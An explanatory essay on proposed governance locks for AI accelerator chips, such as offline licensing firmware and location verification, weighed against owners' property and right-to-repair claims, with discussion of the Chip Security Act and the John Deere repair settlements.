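# Owner control and right-to-repair objections to locked AI accelerators

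## Locked accelerators, ownership and the right to repair

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first made for video games and now common in data centres. Some researchers have proposed giving accelerators a governance lock, a mechanism in the chip or its low-level software that enforces a public rule by limiting what the owner can do with the chip. The objections to such locks resemble the right-to-repair objections that farmers, phone owners and independent mechanics have raised against manufacturers for years.

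A university might buy a used server with eight AI accelerators from a broker after a cloud company retires it. The university has an invoice listing every part, and nobody disputes that it owns the server. When technicians install the server and switch it on, nothing is broken and the operating system lists all eight chips. But the chips are locked, and none will run a job without a new cryptographic permission tied to its serial number. A licensing authority issues these permissions, and it gave the last ones to the cloud company. They have expired, and the authority has no record of the university.

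The case is invented, because governance locks of this kind are still only proposals. The leading US bill, the Chip Security Act, would require location checks on exported chips, not locks. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which contains the bill's text, states that nothing in it directs regulators to require a kill switch.

### Firmware and signatures

Training a model consists largely of repeatedly multiplying big grids of numbers. An ordinary processor handles a few of these multiplications at a time, while an accelerator has thousands of small arithmetic units working in parallel. A server links several accelerators so that they can work on the same model.

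An accelerator needs firmware, the low-level software that starts the chip, sets its speed and sends it work. Whoever controls the firmware largely controls the chip, so makers protect the firmware with a cryptographic signature. The maker keeps a secret number, the private key, and stores a matching public key in the chip, in memory that nobody can rewrite. Before releasing firmware, the maker reduces the file to a short fingerprint and uses the private key to turn the fingerprint into a signature. At start-up, the chip computes the fingerprint again and uses the public key to check it against the signature. If anyone has changed even one character of the file, the check fails and the firmware does not load.

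The public key can only check signatures, not create them, so an owner who has the chip and can read all of its firmware still has no way to make it run a modified version. Firmware protected this way is called signed firmware. Personal computers have used the same idea for years in a feature called Secure Boot, mostly to the owner's benefit, since it stops an intruder from planting hostile code beneath the operating system.

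A governance lock would use the same check to require a signed licence as well as signed firmware. In one version, offline licensing, each licence would cover a set amount of work. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that this greatly changes the engineering, because chip security has historically protected users from outsiders and would now have to treat users as potential attackers. The idea has a commercial precedent in Intel On Demand, under which customers bought licences to unlock certain functions of their processors.

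### Why put the rule in the chip

A government could instead make owners report how they use their accelerators. The United States tried this in 2023 with Executive Order 14110, since revoked, which required developers to tell the federal government about any AI system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Nvidia's H100 accelerator performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its rated peak for 16-bit arithmetic. A server with eight of them would need roughly 400 years to reach the threshold, so the order would not have covered the university.

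Reports depend on the honesty of whoever files them, and they stop nothing by themselves. Smuggling is the clearest example. US export controls are meant to keep advanced accelerators out of certain countries, but O'Gara and colleagues cite evidence that chips have reached those countries on a large scale. A smuggler won't file an honest report, but a smuggled chip that needed a new licence every few weeks would soon be worth very little, whatever the smuggler reported. The same reasoning applies to a treaty between rival governments, since neither would trust the other's account of how it was using its data centres.

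One reason to intervene at the hardware level is that a chip is a physical object that only one party can hold at a time, while data and algorithms are easy to copy and send around the world. Another is that very few companies can design or make the best chips. O'Gara and colleagues add that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so a rule aimed at them should leave nearly all other computing unaffected.

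They are fairly cautious about licensing itself, describing research on it as nascent and presenting it as an option for cases where the risks justify it. They also want hardware mechanisms to apply to the handful of developers at the frontier, who may train a single system on more than 100,000 chips, and not to start-ups and academic researchers. That aim is sensible, but a lock stays in the chip when the chip changes owners, and an accelerator that a frontier developer buys this year may be in a university rack a few years from now. Unless somebody designs a way to release the lock, a rule written for the largest companies will also apply to whoever buys their old equipment.

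### What an owner is entitled to

Owning the server gives the university several entitlements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property and Ownership* (2004) describes the ordinary title to a physical object as a liberty to use it, a right to possess it exclusively, a power to let others use it, and a power to transfer the title to someone else. For a machine, it helps to count modification and repair separately because, although both are arguably just ways of using it, they are what people fight about once software is involved.

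That gives the university five entitlements. It may use the server to run any lawful program for as long as it likes. It may exclude others from the room and from the machine. It may modify the server, for example by writing its own firmware or splitting the eight chips among several smaller computers. It may repair the server or pay a third party to do so. Finally, it may sell the server, which passes these entitlements to the buyer. In the invented case, the university can still exclude people, but for now it can't use the server, and use is most of what a buyer would pay for.

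US courts have recognised repair as part of ownership for more than a century. *Testimony and Statement of Aaron Perzanowski* (Perzanowski, 2023), given to a congressional subcommittee, describes the case of George Doan, a used-book dealer whom the American Book Company sued in 1901. Doan bought soiled and torn children's books and restored them for resale, in some cases making new covers that exactly imitated the originals. The publisher alleged copyright infringement and lost. The appeals court held that owning a book included the right to keep it as near as possible to its original condition, and that denying this right would be "intolerable and odious". The ruling supports repair more strongly than modification, because a right to restore a thing does not obviously include a right to turn it into something else.

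Theorists disagree about whether ownership is anything more than such a list. Supporters of the "bundle of rights" view, which legal theorists usually trace to a 1961 essay by Tony Honoré, say it isn't. They argue that the bundle varies from case to case and that an owner who loses one right still has the others. Critics reply that ownership is a real relation between a person and a thing, and that dividing it up hides why it matters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a third group emphasizes the owner's power to set the agenda for a resource.

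The choice between these views affects how bad a lock looks. Suppose the licensing authority always renews every licence on time. On the bundle view, it is hard to say what the university has lost, since it can run every program it wants. If owning means setting the agenda, the university has lost something from the first day, because somebody else now makes the final decision about whether the server runs.

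No serious account makes ownership absolute, though. A city may let the owner of a historic building use it as a shop, a home or a hotel but forbid replacing it with a skyscraper, and the building is still private property. The encyclopedia cautions that enough rules of this sort would turn the owner into a steward of society's decisions. Whether a restriction on an accelerator violates the owner's property rights therefore depends on which entitlement it takes, how completely, and for what reason.

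### The right to repair, and who sets the lock

The right-to-repair movement asks manufacturers to give owners and independent repairers the parts, tools, software and documents they need to fix a product. It grew as manufacturers put software into products from tractors to hospital ventilators and found they could use it to control who repaired them. Two of the best-known complaints concern John Deere's control of its diagnostic software and Apple's parts pairing, which uses software to tie a component to one device. Seven US states have passed repair laws since 2022 and another 33 are considering bills, according to The Regulatory Review's *Tinkering with the Right to Repair*, but Congress has not passed one. The state laws vary, and New York's does not let independent repairers bypass software locks, which would be the main obstacle to repairing a locked accelerator.

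Manufacturers answer that outside repair endangers safety, cybersecurity, quality and trade secrets. The US Federal Trade Commission found "scant evidence" for such claims, as Communications of the ACM's *Fighting for the Right to Repair* notes. The cybersecurity argument is probably stronger for accelerators than for simple household appliances, because signed firmware keeps attackers out of machines that many customers share.

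These disputes are all with sellers, who usually have money at stake when they keep control of a product after the sale, whether from repair fees or replacement sales. Perzanowski traces legal suspicion of the practice back to fifteenth-century English property law. The reasons for it still sound practical. Later buyers get no proper notice of the restriction, it blocks valuable uses of scarce goods, and everyone who handles the goods must spend effort finding out what rules come with them. Exhaustion, the rule that a patent or copyright holder's control over a particular item ends with its sale, grew out of the same tradition.

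A government that requires a lock has no repair business to protect, so the complaint about monopoly, which drives much of the right-to-repair movement, mostly doesn't apply. Legislatures also routinely restrict the use of private property, and the old rules against sellers' restrictions were never meant to stop them. But a customer who dislikes one maker's terms can try another maker, while a customer who objects to a lock that the law requires of every maker can only seek a remedy through politics or the courts. Some of the older reasons for objecting also apply whoever imposes the lock. The university in the example got no notice, and its server is idle whether the rule is public or private.

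The two kinds of lock may be hard to keep apart in practice, because the maker writes and signs the firmware. A government's lock would very likely depend on the maker's cooperation and perhaps on its keys. Nvidia sells some GPUs for data centres and others for gaming, and customers have bought gaming chips in bulk and connected them to train AI, in breach of Nvidia's terms. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that chip companies have a reason to adopt the technology, since better monitoring of how customers use chips would help Nvidia keep the two markets separate. Owners may see this as a reason for concern, because a mechanism that Congress approved to stop smuggling could end up protecting the price difference between gaming and data-centre chips.

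### Who owns accelerators

The typical accelerator owner is a large technology company, rather than someone like a farmer with one tractor. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. These figures are approximate, since Epoch AI counts chips from five makers, converts them into H100 equivalents by their peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic, and misses some owners. Sales are also concentrated. According to Nvidia's disclosures, which Epoch AI uses in its estimates, the company's four or five largest customers brought in about half of its data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026.

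Google holds around a quarter of all the AI computing capacity sold since 2022, and about three quarters of that comes from TPUs, chips of its own design, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* Because Google is both the maker and the owner of those chips, a manufacturer's lock is no threat to it, and only a government's lock could take away its control of them.

Some of the heaviest users of AI accelerators own very few of them. OpenAI reportedly rents most of its capacity through long-term cloud contracts (Epoch AI, *AI Chip Users Documentation*). Because OpenAI doesn't own the hardware it rents, arguments from ownership reach it only indirectly, through the companies it rents from. Stronger repair rights might also increase renting. In a working paper summarised by The Regulatory Review, Ece Gülserliler, Atalay Atasu and Luk Van Wassenhove argue that repair mandates can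 push producers to lease their products instead of selling them, to keep control.

Universities, small firms and individuals share part of what remains, and they tend to hold fewer and older chips. It is hard to say how many they hold. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) describes data on the big cloud companies, the AI developer xAI and Chinese customers, but no separate count for universities. Their share of the world's computing capacity is surely small, but a lock could burden them more per chip than any other owner. Amazon can settle the terms of a licence for a whole data centre before the chips arrive, and it has lawyers to call on if the authority is slow. A university department with one second-hand server may not learn that it needs a licence until after it has installed the machine.

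## How a lock takes control from the owner, and what US law would require

Ordinary chips already contain every part of the lock that stranded the university's server, but they use those parts for other purposes. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, Petrie (2024) worked out how to combine them. Onni Aarne, Gabriel Kulp and others had already outlined a proposal for offline licensing. Petrie wanted the simplest version that a maker could deliver as a firmware update, even to chips it had already sold, and estimated that a proof of concept would take about three months and a sturdier version six.

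### From start-up to shutdown

When the chip starts, it checks the maker's signature on the firmware. In Petrie's design, that firmware also contains the licensing authority's public key, so an owner cannot replace it with their own key and sign their own licences.

The signature check alone doesn't stop owners from reinstalling last year's firmware, which the maker also signed and which had no licensing code. To prevent this, the chip needs rollback protection, a counter that only goes up and records the lowest firmware version the chip will accept. The counter can be stored in eFuses, microscopic fuses that a current blows permanently. Once the counter reaches 12, the chip will never run version 11 again. Makers introduced rollback protection to keep attackers from bringing back firmware with known security holes, which helps the owner. It also prevents owners from going back to an old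 version when the new one breaks something.

Once the right firmware is running, the chip checks its memory for a licence, a small file that contains one chip's identity number, a licence number, and an allowance of clock cycles (ticks of the chip's internal clock). Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last about a week on a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second. The authority signs the file with its private key. The chip accepts the licence only if the signature is valid, the identity number matches its own, the allowance makes sense, and the licence number is higher than any it has used before. The last check prevents anyone from using a licence twice. It requires secure memory, because the record of used licences must survive a power cut and the owner must not be able to erase it.

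The chip then adds the allowance to a meter and works normally while the clock runs the meter down. At zero it stops and checks for another licence. If there isn't one, it returns an error message and does no more computing. This kind of lock is fail-closed, meaning the chip stops working without a valid licence. A fail-open lock would let the chip keep working, perhaps while sending a warning. A maker could also have the firmware slow the chip down, which would at least let the owner finish a job or save the results.

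Small engineering choices have a large effect on the burden on the owner. In Petrie's basic version, a chip that loses power also loses the rest of its licence, so restarting a server halfway through a licence wastes the other half. Petrie also guesses that a chip might have only tens or hundreds of spare bits of secure memory for recording licences. If each licence uses up one bit, a chip with 60 spare bits can accept only 60 licences, and each would have to last a month to cover five years. An old chip could therefore run out of room for licences while the authority was still willing to issue them. Petrie's fallback for chips without suitable memory is to request fresh authorisation at every start-up, which solves the storage problem but makes the owner depend on the authority each time.

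Nvidia's public documents suggest that the H100 already has the necessary security features, so an update could in principle add the lock to chips that people bought without one. Owners would have little reason to install it. Petrie suggests that governments compel them to where they can. Elsewhere, owners who declined might lose their warranty, or lose favourable treatment from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export-control office, when they buy more chips. This part of the proposal looks most like the seller's restrictions that right-to-repair campaigners object to, because it changes what a product does after the customer has paid for it.

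Petrie expects approved owners to find the requirements fairly unobtrusive, since they could automate most of the reporting and most AI chips belong to large companies. An owner with offline machines could collect the chips' identity numbers and email them to the regulator. The proposal also doesn't let chip makers decide who gets a licence, since they might approve doubtful customers to avoid bad publicity.

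### Why the permission has to expire

A lock that has to work against an unwilling owner must stop the chip whenever a signed permission, which the owner cannot forge, fails to arrive. Engineers call this a dead man's switch, after the control that a train driver must keep holding for the train to keep moving. Leaving every chip running and sending a stop signal only to the few in the wrong hands would be kinder to owners, but whoever holds a chip could block the signal by pulling out a plug. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, points out that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown place that is shielded from radio signals and disconnected from the internet.

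Permission can fail to arrive even when the owner has done nothing wrong. The authority might have an outage, lose its funding, or have a dispute with the government of the country where the owner works. The chip cannot distinguish these cases from theft, so it stops in all of them.

The length of the licence determines how soon. Suppose each licence covers 10²¹ arithmetic operations, and the chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. Accelerators spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume the chip runs at 40% of its peak, or 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second:

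10²¹ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 29 days.

If the authority disappears right after issuing a licence, this chip can run for another 29 days at most. If it disappears at a random point in the licence period, the owner has about two weeks on average. A chip used at 10% of its peak would last about 116 days. A meter that counted clock cycles, as in Petrie's firmware design, would remove most of that difference, because the clock ticks whether or not the chip is doing useful work. If the allowance is lost when the chip powers off, a single power cut could end the grace period within a day.

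Owners could protect themselves against outages by stockpiling licences. Petrie's 2024 paper treats this as an attack and suggests that regulators demand proof that a chip has used its old licences before they issue more. That makes sense against a smuggler, but a hospital running diagnostic software would want a reserve for much the same reason it keeps a diesel generator. No licence length suits both purposes, because each extra day of protection for an honest owner also gives a thief another day of computing. Petrie's 2025 paper suggests a validity period of days, which should leave time to restore contact by satellite or carry licences to the data centre on a storage device.

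### Locks in the circuits of future chips

A firmware lock relies on a few components, and someone with good laboratory equipment might physically defeat one of them. To address this, Petrie proposed in 2025 that the lock be built into the circuits of new chips. Thousands of small "security blocks" would sit among the ordinary circuits, each controlling something the chip needs to work, such as a piece of addition logic or a switch that routes data. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of the transistors in a chip the size of the H100, which has 80 billion.

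Each block generates a long random number, called a nonce, which the owner forwards to the authority. The authority signs a licence that is valid only for that number, and the block adds the new allowance to its meter. Each nonce is different, so an old licence can't be reused. An attacker who disabled one block would gain almost nothing, because the others would still restrict their own parts of the chip.

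The same redundancy makes the owner more dependent on the authority. Every meter starts at zero when the chip powers on, so each block needs a new licence. In one calculation, Petrie assumes 1,000 blocks per chip. At that number, the university's eight-chip server would need 8,000 new licences each time somebody switched it on. Software could presumably handle the exchange without anyone noticing, but only if the authority replied.

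The lock in the security blocks would also be harder to retire than a firmware lock, which its maker can release by signing new firmware without the licensing code. The security blocks have the authority's public key wired in at the factory, and no update can change it. One very large final licence would not free owners either, because the allowance would be lost at the next restart. The authority could publish its private key so that owners could sign their own licences, but that would unlock every chip that relied on the key, including smuggled ones. Petrie lists the loss of the authority's keys as a threat to the system, because it would permanently disable the chips, and recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places.

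Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) describe a more ambitious system in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, written for ARIA, a British government research agency. They would seal each accelerator and its memory in an enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor. All data and instructions going to or from the accelerator would pass through this processor, which could confirm facts about the work without revealing the details. For instance, a government could prove to a rival that it had trained a model with less than an agreed amount of computing, while keeping the exact amount and the method secret. The researchers want the design to be open source so that owners and foreign governments could inspect the processor monitoring their chips.

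The guarantee processor does not have to enforce any rules. If it does, the proposal leaves open who should set them, with options ranging from the chip's owner to a group of states voting together. An owner who sets the rules gives up no control and may gain a way to reassure customers. If a group of states sets them, the device is a governance lock, and it is far more capable than Petrie's firmware because it could permit some kinds of training and block others.

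The owner would probably depend on somebody else's updates. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the guarantee processor could block the chip unless it receives new firmware regularly, perhaps every three months, with the interval adjusted as needed. This amounts to an expiring permission. The enclosure would also make repair harder, because any attempt to tamper with it would wipe the secret keys inside, and the makers could choose to have it destroy the accelerator as well. The design keeps this tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

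### What each kind of rule takes from the owner

The same hardware can enforce very different rules, and the owner's loss depends more on the rule than on the hardware. The maker could build in a fixed rule that needs nobody's approval afterwards. For example, firmware might prevent a chip from working in a cluster of more than a thousand chips. The university would lose a small part of its right to use the server, but with only eight chips it would never notice. A buyer could read about the limit before paying, and the chip would keep working if the regulator closed down. The regulator has more reason than the owner to dislike a fixed rule, because a limit that seems right when the chip is made may be badly wrong four years later. Petrie and colleagues made their system updateable largely for that reason.

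A discretionary licence, such as the one in Petrie's firmware design, makes every use of the chip, however harmless, depend on the authority's continued approval. An owner who can run any program today may be unable to run any next month. The licence also weakens the owner's power to sell the chip, because the owner cannot promise that the authority will license the buyer.

Location verification does not by itself restrict how the owner uses the chip. In the usual version, a trusted server at a known address sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes a millisecond or less, the chip can be no more than 100 kilometres away. Network delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never nearer. The check does limit the owner's right to exclude others, because the owner must let an outsider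 exchange messages with the machine and learn roughly where it is. Location verification becomes a lock if failing the check shuts the chip down, because the owner can then use the chip only if it passes. Petrie and colleagues mention this option, in which a chip would stop working if it could not prove that it was near a trusted server.

All of these rules take away part of the owner's right to modify. An owner who could rewrite the firmware could delete the cluster limit, the licence meter or the location software, so whoever imposes the rule must also stop the owner from changing the code that enforces it.

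Many people have already bought graphics processors with a built-in limit on how they can be used. In early 2021 gamers were struggling to find graphics cards, partly because people were buying them to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency whose network then paid participants to perform repetitive calculations called hashes. That February Nvidia launched its GeForce RTX 3060 card with software that detected Ethereum mining and cut mining speed by about half, while games ran at full speed. In May the company extended the limit to newly made RTX 3060 Ti, 3070 and 3080 cards, and had them labelled "Lite Hash Rate", or LHR, so that buyers could tell them from the older, unrestricted versions. It did not apply the limit to cards that customers already owned.

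This scheme treated owners better than most of the proposals for accelerators would. Buyers of the later cards could see the restriction on the label, it affected only one use, and nobody had to renew anything. Nvidia's motive was partly commercial, though, because it introduced a separate line of processors for miners at the same time. The scheme lost its purpose in September 2022, when Ethereum switched to a system that needs no mining, and the following month users reported that a new Nvidia driver had dropped the limit. No law required Nvidia to remove it, but the company no longer had a reason to keep it. A government agency may take longer to decide that it no longer needs a rule of its own.

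Petrie's 2024 paper says offline licensing would probably be easier to build than Nvidia's mining limits, since the chip would not have to tell one kind of work from another. Nvidia had to write software that could recognise mining, while an expired licence stops every kind of work, including games and cancer research.

### The Chip Security Act

Huizenga offered the newest text of the Chip Security Act as an amendment to the House's annual defence bill in June 2026. Within a year of the Act becoming law, the Secretary of Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced data-centre chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow reliable verification of whether a chip has been illegally diverted to a "destination of concern", which means a country under a US arms embargo or any other country the Secretary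 names. The rule would not cover chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres, such as gaming cards.

Despite its name, the mechanism can be something outside the chip. One option is the timed location check. Another is a periodic audit or inventory at the customer's site, which directly affects the right to exclude because an inspector enters the premises. A company headquartered in the United States could instead attest that it has accounted for all its chips, if it certifies that it keeps secure control of their operation and disposal, and of any repairs it carries out or supervises. It is unclear how that certification would treat repairs by outsiders. The Secretary may also accept any other method that shows "with significant confidence" that a chip has not gone astray.

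The amendment does not make a chip stop working when its location check fails, so the scheme is fail-open. Commerce may require a report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, after allowing reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism. Penalties under export-control law would fall on people and companies. The Secretary could also keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, which would matter greatly to anyone selling a used chip.

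Kill switches are one item in the amendment's list of things that the Act does not "direct the Secretary" to do. The list also includes geofencing (confining a device to an area), any other mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, location checks that would need physical changes to hardware, and applying any requirement to chips in the United States.

The word "direct" is important in that passage because not directing an official to do something is different from forbidding it. Congress could have written that the Secretary "may not require" a kill switch. The difference hardly matters for chips in the United States, because the main requirements apply only to exports and to transfers abroad. The Act would not cover the university in the example if it were in Ohio. If it were in Germany and bought its server from a German cloud company, the purchase would probably count as a transfer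 within a foreign country, and the Act would apply.

The difference could matter more for kill switches, because the amendment gives the Secretary a further power. Within two years of the Act becoming law, and then every year for three more years, Commerce must assess whether to improve the mechanisms. The assessment must cover ways to prevent tampering and any other method the Secretary thinks appropriate for preventing "unauthorized use, access, or exploitation" of the chips. Within two years of each assessment, the Secretary may require "enhanced" or additional mechanisms on chips sent or transferred abroad. If the Act became law in December 2026, this power could last until about the end of 2033.

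Offline licensing is a method of preventing unauthorised use, so a future Secretary could argue that it qualifies. A chip maker would reply that the mechanisms named in the Act all detect diversion and none disables anything, and that the Act's mention of kill switches shows Congress disapproved of them. It could add that the Secretary must give priority to reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks when developing enhanced requirements. The maker's reading fits the bill's purpose better, though the wording supports the Secretary at least as well. The June text therefore leaves room for a dispute over whether Commerce could later add governance locks for exported chips, and it would be wrong to call it a ban on them.

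It is still unclear whether the June wording will survive. In July, Chow reported a move to add three export-control measures aimed at China to the defence bill (*Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). The House passed its version of the bill that month (Office of the Speaker, *House passes FY27 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2026). On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip measures for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026, citing Politico). A day later, Faisal wrote that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed, and that they might release the combined text within days (*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026).

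Faisal summarises the Chip Security Act as requiring location tracking or inventory monitoring of advanced chips shipped abroad. That broadly matches the June amendment, but it doesn't show what happened to the sentence about kill switches or to the power over enhanced mechanisms. Both chambers still have to pass the final defence bill, and the president has to sign it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the measure has a better chance of becoming law as part of one than it would alone.

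Earlier changes to the text mostly favoured the industry. The version the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 required mechanisms "to the maximum extent practicable", while the June amendment requires them only so far as they are consistent with recommendations that Commerce itself will send to Congress. The Secretary could also waive the requirements on several grounds, including an undue burden on American competitiveness. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, finds that the March version has longer deadlines than the May 2025 original and assumes this resulted from pressure by the Semiconductor Industry Association. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, also objects that audits need only be "periodic", because an owner with something to hide could move the evidence before the auditors arrived. Nuclear inspections, by contrast, come at random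 or with very short notice.

Nvidia has opposed kill switches but has been more willing to accept tracking. In 2025 it told policymakers that its chips "do not and should not" have kill switches (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips*, 2025). On November 30, 2026, it announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, newer companies that specialise in renting out AI computing, to use its free Fleet Intelligence software. Nvidia said this would help with "possible smuggling and diversion", according to Martin (2026) in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. Martin expects the requirement to affect Nvidia's partners, especially those in Malaysia and Singapore.

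Suppliers may therefore demand location verification from some owners before any law requires it. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that Nvidia gave no start date. It also cites an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That would usually be enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, which is most of what an export rule needs, but not to distinguish the approved data centre from a warehouse across town.

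## Repairs that need the maker's software: John Deere tractors and AI servers

An accelerator with an expired licence stops working even though nothing in it is broken. Owners can face a similar problem after a real breakdown if the machine won't run again until someone connects the maker's software to it. American farmers have complained about this for years to Deere & Company, which makes John Deere tractors and combine harvesters. In 2026 Deere settled with farmers and, separately, with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and five states. The FTC settlement describes what an owner needs from a manufacturer to repair a machine that depends on software.

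### Fault codes and new controllers

A modern combine contains a network of small computers, called controllers, that run the engine, transmission and other systems. When a sensor gives a reading outside the expected range, a controller records a fault code, and for some faults it also cuts the engine's power or keeps the machine from starting. Even if the cause is a cheap sensor that a farmer can replace in the field, the machine may not work properly until someone plugs in a computer to read and clear the code.

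A failed controller causes more trouble, because the replacement needs the right software and has to be matched to the machine. Even after a farmer bolts it in and reconnects every wire, the combine won't work until someone programs the new part.

Deere's program for these jobs was called Service ADVISOR. The FTC alleged that Deere gave the full version only to authorised dealers, according to a summary of the case by the law firm Paul Weiss. Farmers and independent repairers could get a weaker version, which could not reprogram controllers, offered only some of the diagnostics and had no access to Deere's database of known faults and fixes. A farmer might have the right part and know how to fit it, but still have to wait for a dealer's technician during the harvest.

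### The monopoly complaint

The FTC, Illinois and Minnesota sued Deere in January 2025, and Arizona, Michigan and Wisconsin joined the next month. They accused Deere of monopolising "restricted repairs", meaning those that nobody could complete without the full software. Only Deere knew enough about its machines to write such software, so it controlled who could compete for the repairs by choosing who received it. According to the complaint, farmers paid more and waited longer as a result. They also had dealers do jobs that an independent mechanic could have done, presumably because it made little sense to use two repairers for one machine.

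Deere replied that it could not be monopolising a repair market in which it sold nothing, since its dealers carried out the repairs. Judge Iain Johnston rejected that argument in June 2025. He considered whether Deere had the power to control prices or exclude competitors, and found that the complaint plausibly described that power. Deere decided who could use the software and made large profits from the parts that dealers sold. The complaint cites internal documents in which the company treated its repair restrictions as a way to expand its parts business.

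Johnston also considered whether repairs to a single brand can be a market, since a farmer who dislikes Deere's policy could buy a different tractor. A 1992 Supreme Court decision involving Kodak held that they can be if customers cannot work out a product's lifetime cost when they buy it. Johnston thought even farmers who knew about the restrictions might not foresee what they would cost over the life of the machine. Johnston's rulings decided only that the complaint made a proper legal claim. The case never reached trial, and Deere neither admits nor denies the allegations.

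### The FTC settlement

On July 8, 2026, the FTC announced a settlement with Deere that would last ten years. The text of the settlement, *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, 2026), requires Deere to give owners and independent repairers repair resources equivalent to those its dealers have. An appendix lists 27 functions that owners must be able to perform, including reading and clearing fault codes, running tests to confirm that a repair has worked, calibrating the equipment, and restarting it after an emissions-related shutdown. Owners must also be able to replace controllers and load software onto them, which includes "pairing" new electronic parts with the machine.

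Deere has until December 31, 2026, to let owners run diagnostics and reprogram parts offline, which should help on farms with poor internet connections. The order also covers future repair tools, once more than half of Deere's US dealer locations have them. *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2026) explains that by then a tool is past the experimental stage and likely to affect competition. Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, voted against filing the suit in 2025, partly because settlement talks were under way.

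Besides the listed functions, the order covers anything else a machine needs to work fully "in accordance with factory specifications". That phrase also limits Deere's obligation, because it must help farmers restore a tractor but not redesign it. US courts have long treated repair in much the same way, as in the case of George Doan's second-hand books.

Deere may charge for the tools, but only on "fair and reasonable terms", and the order gives seven factors for judging them:

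- what dealers pay for similar items, after discounts
- what it costs Deere to prepare, maintain and distribute the item
- what other makers of farm equipment charge
- whether owners and independent repairers can afford it
- how Deere distributes it
- how much people use it
- inflation

There is no formula for combining these factors and no maximum price. A dealer that uses the software every day might pay little per repair, but the factors don't determine what a farmer who needs it twice a year should pay. Ferguson says the affordability factor should stop Deere from pricing tools out of reach. Freshfields' *FTC's John Deere Settlement Signals Scrutiny of Aftermarket Repair Restrictions* (2026) points out that this flexible test leaves the FTC discretion, so a lot will depend on how closely it monitors Deere's prices.

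Another weakness involves an engine maker that never signed the settlement. The company, identified in the public text only as "Company A", supplies engines for a limited number of Deere models. Owners of those machines will not get some of the diagnostic and reprogramming functions for the engines unless Company A approves. Deere must use its "reasonable best efforts" to get that approval, but the order sets no deadline for Company A to answer.

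Campaigners disagree about how much the settlement will change. Willie Cade, a board member of the advocacy group Repair.org, calls it positive but insufficient in WMPL's *Deere settlement is a win for the Right to Repair* (2026). Cade is not sure that the list includes everything the dealers' software can do, and wants a third party to check. In the same article, Claire Kelloway, a researcher at the Open Markets Institute, praises the list's detail but says a victory at trial could have set a stronger precedent.

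Cade's request for an outside check seems reasonable, because Deere writes its own reports to the FTC, and an inspector reading them may not notice a missing function that a mechanic would find in an afternoon by comparing the two programs. Deere must file these reports every 60 days until it has released all the tools, and then once a year. It must also tell the FTC within ten days if it gives most dealer locations a new tool without planning an equivalent for farmers. FTC staff can inspect Deere's records on five days' notice.

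Formal access to repair software may also change less than either side expects. Deere now sells owners a program called PRO Service, which connects to a machine by cable or Wi-Fi. A WIRED article from September 2026, quoted in Tsai (2026), *John Deere Right-to-Repair Settlement*, reports that the program had about a thousand daily users a year after its launch.

The order becomes legally binding only when Johnston signs it. The FTC still listed the case as pending in the summer of 2026, and in mid-August WMPL described the settlement as proposed. Deere has agreed to follow the terms while the court considers them.

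### The $99 million class settlement

Farmers had sued Deere separately, and in spring 2026 the company agreed to pay $99 million to settle. The University of Maryland's *In re*, a legal guide for farmers, describes the terms. The money is for anyone in the United States who paid Deere or its dealers to repair large farm equipment between January 10, 2018, and May 18, 2026. That group numbers well over 200,000 farmers. Each farmer's share depends on the hours of repair labour. Deere also promised ten years of access to repair tools, including offline diagnostics by the end of 2026.

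*'What're We Doing Here?' Judge Asks FTC After Deere Deal* (Koenig, 2026) reports that these promises overlap so much with what the FTC wanted that Johnston asked in April whether the agency still had a case to pursue. 404 Media's *Farmers Finally Get a John Deere Right to Repair Agreement* finds that the FTC's later order has a better-defined price test and stronger enforcement than the class settlement. The order also leaves farmers free to sue Deere themselves, whereas the settlement would stop the farmers it covers from bringing future repair cases. Wilson Farms, one of the plaintiffs, filed a 53-page objection to the settlement largely for that reason.

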